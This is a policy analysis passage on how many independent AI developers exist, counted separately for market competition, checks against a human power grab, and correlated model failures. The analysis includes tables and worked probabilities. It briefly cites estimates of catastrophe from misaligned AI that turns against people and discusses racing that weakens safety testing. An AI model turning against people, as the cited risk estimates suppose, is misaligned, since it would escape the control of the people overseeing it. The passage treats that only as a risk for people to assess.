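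Davidson thinks one good developer outweighs one bad one now and will for the next few years. But he accepts that the balance could easily reverse once AI is superhuman, because it might then be able to design weapons that could end the world. So the two sides could agree that several developers are better while models are weak enough to contain, and still disagree about how long that will last.

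They also start from different views of how likely AI is to turn against people. Forethought's authors put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many people who work on the problem would give. If the risk were higher, a merger's safety benefits would be more likely to outweigh the harm from concentrating power, which is their main worry, but they had not modelled this trade-off.

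### Racing

The calculation so far assumes that each developer's chance of failure doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. Competition probably changes that chance, because a company that fears being overtaken has a reason to test less and release sooner. If racing raised each of three developers' chance of failure from 10% to 15%, containment would have to work about 75% of the time, rather than 63%, for the three to be safer than one unhurried project.

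Competition can also push developers to be safer. Forethought suggests that companies may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products because customers want them. If this lowered each developer's chance of failure to 7%, containment would need to work only about half the time. But customers can reward safety only when they can see it, so a hidden flaw doesn't affect sales until it causes trouble.

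The companies' frontier safety frameworks could be a sign that they compete on safety. The critic thought companies had felt pressure to publish the early frameworks but not to make them good. Neither view is backed by a measurement of how much racing changes the chance of failure.

Racing can also cause developers to fail together. Suppose that in calm times each of three developers has a 5% chance of failure, but that a quarter of the time a race breaks out and raises everyone's chance to 25%. Each developer's average chance of failure is 10%, but the chance that all three fail is about 0.4%, four times what it would be if their failures were independent. This can happen even if they share no owner, supplier or training data, because fear of each other is enough to start a race.

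Merging the Western developers would remove the race between them, but not the one with China. Forethought argues that speeding up American AI could reduce racing, since a country with a long lead can pause when AI becomes most dangerous without being overtaken. A merged project might gain that lead by combining the developers' compute, or lose it through bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas. If the public had accepted the merger as a way to beat China, pausing to use the lead for safety might be politically harder.

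Regulation could slow a race without a merger. Forethought mentions requiring a central body's approval before any company trains a significantly more capable model. The critic says that rules this strict amount to centralisation, because one authority would decide who trains what. Davidson disagrees, because several companies would still have frontier models of their own. An approval rule could reduce the number of chances for a catastrophe while leaving other developers able to respond when one goes wrong. But like any common rule, it could have a gap that affects every developer at once.

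## Counting the same developers for each of the three risks

The calculations above used invented numbers of developers. Real developers are harder to count because the number depends on which cause might affect them. This section counts seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX's xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) once for each risk.

### Competition

For competition, two developers count as one if the same person or company controls both. If one owns just part of the other or depends on its compute, they count separately and the link is marked, because it can weaken competition without ending it.

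All seven developers count separately because no person or company controls more than one of them. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but its own co-founders control it. Tech Jack Solutions reported that Musk was due to keep 85.1% of SpaceX's votes after its IPO, but xAI is the only one of the seven that SpaceX owns.

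Four of the developers have marks for ties to other developers. Google has one for its non-voting stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic has one for running Claude on Google's and SpaceX's computers. xAI has one because its owner collects rent from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has the faintest mark, for sharing two investors, Microsoft and Amazon, with Anthropic. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have no mark, but they publish less about their suppliers than Anthropic does.

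Treating these marks as mergers would be a mistake. If seven equal developers had no ties, the effective number of competitors would be 7, and Google's stake in Anthropic would lower it only to about 6.87. A contract also limits how far the stake can grow. If Google's latest purchase would take it past an agreed ownership limit, Google would buy less and put the rest of the money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

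Partial ties also don't carry over from one company to the next. If one person controls companies A, B and C, all three answer to that person. But OpenAI shares investors with Anthropic, and Anthropic rents from xAI's owner. Neither fact gives OpenAI a reason to compete less hard against xAI. Merging companies along every tie would put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in one group and cut the count from seven to four, which makes no sense for companies that compete for customers every day.

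A bigger problem with the count of seven is that the developers are very different sizes. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. If OpenAI and Anthropic earned the same amount and the six Chinese firms split theirs evenly, those eight companies would be about as concentrated as 2.4 equal competitors. Any less even split would lower that number. Revenue understates the competitive pressure from companies that give their models away, but a count of seven clearly overstates how competitive the market is.

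### Checks on power

The number of checks on a power grab is the number of developers that the person attempting it neither runs nor could disable.

Six developers remain, because the head of OpenAI has no compute to withhold from anyone. American courts and generals might not trust evidence from two of the six, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and excluding them leaves four.

A US president has some authority over all five American developers, so only DeepSeek and Alibaba count as independent of the president. By the same rule, only the five American developers count as independent of a Chinese leader.

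Leaving out the five American developers is too strict, because a president's order may not work. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and survived. Using the earlier invented numbers, suppose the order works half the time, each American developer has a 30% chance of resisting when it fails, and each Chinese developer has a 10% chance of resisting either way. The chance that at least one developer resists is then 19% if the order works and 86% if it fails, or about 53% overall. Most of that 53% comes from the American developers, so "two" is best read as the number left if the order works.

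Compute suppliers are the hardest case to classify, because most can hurt a developer without stopping it. We count a supplier as able to disable a developer if it provides at least half of the developer's compute. That threshold is arbitrary, and the result depends on it.

Sean spread Anthropic's minimum payments evenly over each contract, which gives about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. SpaceX's $3.1 billion a month comes to $37.2 billion a year. That gives SpaceX 52% of the money going to the four, Google 23%, Amazon 15% and Microsoft 9%. But Anthropic also has other suppliers, and money is a poor measure of computing power when some chips cost more than others, so SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power could easily be less than half.

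If it is right, the head of SpaceX, who also runs xAI, could disable Anthropic, leaving five developers as checks on him. With a threshold of a fifth, the head of Google could disable Anthropic too, leaving five checks on him instead of six. Amazon would not reach even that threshold, although Anthropic calls it its "primary cloud provider" in an announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investor.

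The developers' names matter as much as their number, because the counts for two people don't show how many checks would remain if they plotted together. There are six checks on the head of OpenAI and five on the head of SpaceX, but only four would remain if the two plotted together, because OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would all drop out.

### Why correlated failure has no whole number

For correlated failure, merging developers whose models make the same mistakes can give a misleading count. Suppose models A, B and C, each from a different developer, each get 20 questions wrong out of 100. B shares 12 mistakes with A and 12 with C, but A and C share only four, which is what chance predicts. If two developers merge when their models share more than half of their mistakes, A merges with B and B merges with C, so all three count as one even though A and C are effectively independent. Counting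 three ignores B's overlap with both, and counting two by merging B with either A or C ignores its equal overlap with the other.

A pair of developers can need two numbers, one for how well each backs up the other. Suppose a developer copies a rival's answers and makes all 20 of the rival's mistakes plus 20 of its own. The copier is useless as a backup for the rival because it fails whenever the rival does, but the rival is a fair backup for the copier because it correctly answers half of the 40 questions the copier gets wrong.

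The formula for averaging correlated errors gives a different number of independent forecasters for each task. Spiro's three forecasting models had an average correlation of 0.77. If that held for all seven developers, they would be equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. On a task where the correlation was 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 3.2.

A distinction that Tieman and Markou borrow from ecology explains why the kind of diversity that matters depends on the failure it is meant to guard against. Several species may do the same job in an ecosystem, such as pollinating flowers, but having several protects the ecosystem from a drought only if they respond to drought differently. Similarly, two AI models with different writing styles may still miss the same security flaw.

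Ranking pairs is more useful than counting. By likely shared lineage, the pairs with the most evidence behind them are:

1. DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen on its own R1 model's answers and released them.
2. DeepSeek and OpenAI. DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data held many answers from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI accuses it of deliberate distillation too.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought methods with them.
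4. DeepSeek and Anthropic. Anthropic's accusation involves about 150,000 exchanges, a small number by the standards of training data.
5. DeepSeek and Meta. DeepSeek also adapted Meta's Llama, but Meta's newer Muse models may have little in common with Llama.

The order is a judgement. DeepSeek appears so often partly because its links are the best documented, and a company that hid its sources better would rank too low. The other 16 pairs, including OpenAI and xAI, have no well-documented link beyond the public web, published methods and people changing jobs. Tieman and Markou found that answers from GPT-5.6 and Grok were slightly less alike than their mix of characters predicted, which fits a low rank for OpenAI and xAI.

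Kim and colleagues found that models' accuracy predicted their shared mistakes better than having the same developer did, so the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may share more mistakes than their places in this ranking suggest.

### The table

An asterisk marks a judgement. The last column gives the developer with the strongest known link by lineage.

| Developer | Competitor | Check on the head of OpenAI | Check on a US president | Check on the head of SpaceX | Closest known relative |
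|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, marked | No | No* | Yes | DeepSeek* |
| Anthropic | Yes, marked | Yes | No* | No* | OpenAI* |
| Google | Yes, marked | Yes | No* | Yes* | None known |
| xAI | Yes, marked | Yes | No* | No | None known |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes | DeepSeek* |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Alibaba* |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | DeepSeek* |
| **Count** | **7, with 4 marked** | **6*** | **2*** | **5*** | **No whole number** |

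The competition column has the strongest evidence, because who controls each developer is mostly public record. The president column has the weakest, because nobody has tested whether a president could make all five American developers give in at once, or whether either Chinese company would help Americans resist.

### What a raw count can prove

The raw number of developers is an upper limit on the number of independent ones, because merging developers or leaving some out can only lower the count. Two developers can't count as three independent ones, whatever the cause. A small raw number is therefore enough to show a shortage, but a large one doesn't rule it out, because the true number for a given cause could be anything from the raw count down to zero.

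That gap can be wide. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of developers at what it calls the economic frontier, those whose models offer the best performance for their price, rose from 2 to 8 in about three years.

When there were 2 developers at that frontier, no customer there could have had three independent suppliers. Now that there are 8, customers might have up to eight. The same brief warns that Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. If most of the 47 developers need Nvidia's chips, the increase from 9 developers to 47 did little to protect anyone from a decision by Nvidia.

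The ceiling may matter more in future, because rising training costs reduce the number of developers. Forethought argued that this needn't leave only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can cover its costs with half the revenue. By the same reasoning, three or four developers might survive, and a tie between two of them would then matter far more than it does among seven.

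### Developers who are not on the list

A small count shows only that few developers are on the list. A developer slightly behind the frontier may still be able to fill the same role.

Open-weight developers are the main example. Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face fell back on after the break-in, is not among the seven. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, performing about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The OECD credits open models with putting price pressure on the leading companies, and its quality-adjusted index of AI prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. So Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Mistral probably belong on the list for competition.

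Developers of open models may also help people resist a power grab, if there are computers to run those models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies, universities and governments have some of the rest, and could run an open model on it without permission from any of the five.

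A six-month lag matters more when research is faster, so how long this lasts depends on the speed of progress. The lag matters less for correlated failure, because less capable models tend to share fewer mistakes with the best ones. An older model may therefore be a worse backup but fail more independently.

### Measures that help with one risk and hurt with another

A measure can raise the count in one column of the table and lower it in another. Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model, or to offer them cheap access to models close to its best. Either would help competition and checks on the leader's chief executive by keeping the leader from pulling too far ahead, but rivals using those models would inherit their flaws.

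Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that at least one has a flaw is 9.6%, and the chance that all five do is about 3 in a billion. If four of them license the fifth's model and neither add nor fix any flaws, both chances become 2%. Licensing would cut the series risk (that at least one developer has a flaw) by almost four fifths, but raise the parallel risk (that all five do) from almost nothing. Distillation has the same effects to a lesser degree, because the copy keeps some traits of its own.

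Safety methods that developers share have a similar effect, because they make each developer safer but leave the same gaps at all of them. Restricting the best models to trusted users is also meant to improve safety, but it weakens competition and checks on power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but objects that limiting access for safety lets a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. He wants a well-funded research commons that can compete with those companies. The commons would need its own rules, since anything it released openly would also be available to people who want to build such weapons.

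Renting compute to a weaker rival can keep that rival in business. A developer that existed only because SpaceX rented it computers would count as a competitor and as a check on the head of OpenAI, but not as a check on the head of SpaceX, who could shut it down by ending the rental.

A strong new developer in France would raise the number of competitors from seven to eight and the number of checks on a US president from two to three. It would also be one more company that could build something dangerous, and Washington could not order it to stop. If it caught up by training on American models' answers, it would offer little protection against a flaw in those models.

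Merging the five American developers would have the largest effects. The number of competitors would fall from seven to three, and only DeepSeek and Alibaba would remain as checks on the head of the merged project. In return, the race among the five would end, and there might be fewer chances for something to go wrong. Letting private companies adapt and sell the merged project's models would restore much of the competition, but those companies' models would all have the same lineage.

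A merger would leave the president column at two, which is a weakness of the count. Today a president has to get five managements to comply, and any one of them can sue, leak or refuse. The rule excludes all five whether they are separate or merged, so the table leaves out much of the case against merging them.

### The case for a single count

Companies are easy to count, but judging their ties requires contracts that are mostly private. In November 2026 Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 ties, counting Google's shares and its cloud contract separately. Only four of the 18 appeared by name in both sides' filings. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but its prospectus does not name Akamai. Two analysts could read every filing and still disagree about the table, and a lobbyist could exploit the disagreement.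 A lawmaker who wants a rule that survives in court therefore has good reason to prefer a simple count of companies.

Ties also tend to occur together. In its prospectus, Anthropic said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", EconoTimes reported. The five American developers share a government and a chip manufacturer, and they hire from the same pool of researchers. If ties always occurred together, a developer that was independent in one way would be independent in every way, and one count of independent developers would be enough for all three risks.

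The table counters that argument, because the same seven developers count as 7, 6, 2 and 5 on different measures, and correlated failure gives no whole number. DeepSeek is one of only two developers beyond a US president's reach, yet it appears in four of the five pairs with the most evidence of shared lineage. Counting it as independent would be right when assessing checks on power, but quite possibly wrong when assessing correlated failure.

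The single count is also easier to dispute than it looks. The OECD's figures of 47 and 8 come from the same brief and differ because it uses different cutoffs, so people can accurately cite 47 to argue that the market is healthy or 8 to argue that it is an oligopoly.

Suppose an official has to decide whether Meta may buy xAI from SpaceX. The purchase would reduce both the raw count and the number of competitors from seven to six. The number of checks on a US president would stay at two. The number of checks on the head of SpaceX would stay at five, because he would no longer run xAI, but xAI and Meta would count as one developer. The official would learn about competition from the raw count, but very little else.

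### What to report instead

Regulators, think tanks, newspapers and anyone else who counts developers should name the cause next to the number and list the developers counted. "Seven competitors" and "two developers that a US president could not order to stop" are both short enough for a headline and specific enough that readers have little reason to use one for the other's purpose. Judgements should be marked, as they are in the table, so that readers can change one and see how the total changes.

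A useful report on correlated failure would be a grid of model pairs. Each cell would give the share of one model's failures on a named task that the other model shares, with a separate cell for each direction. Testing companies could publish much of this now because they already have the results for each scenario.

Developers need to disclose more about their ties to suppliers. New York will already require large developers to list their major owners. It could also ask them to name every supplier that provides more than a fifth of their compute, and to report that supplier's share and how much notice it must give before cutting off service. Companies would object that this helps their rivals, so a regulator might publish the shares in broad ranges and keep the rest confidential.

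Each count also needs a date, because it can change without any developer entering or leaving the market. If Anthropic's long-term capacity arrives on time in 2027 and SpaceX's share of its compute falls well below half, Anthropic will again count as a check on the head of SpaceX, and the number in that column will rise from five to six.
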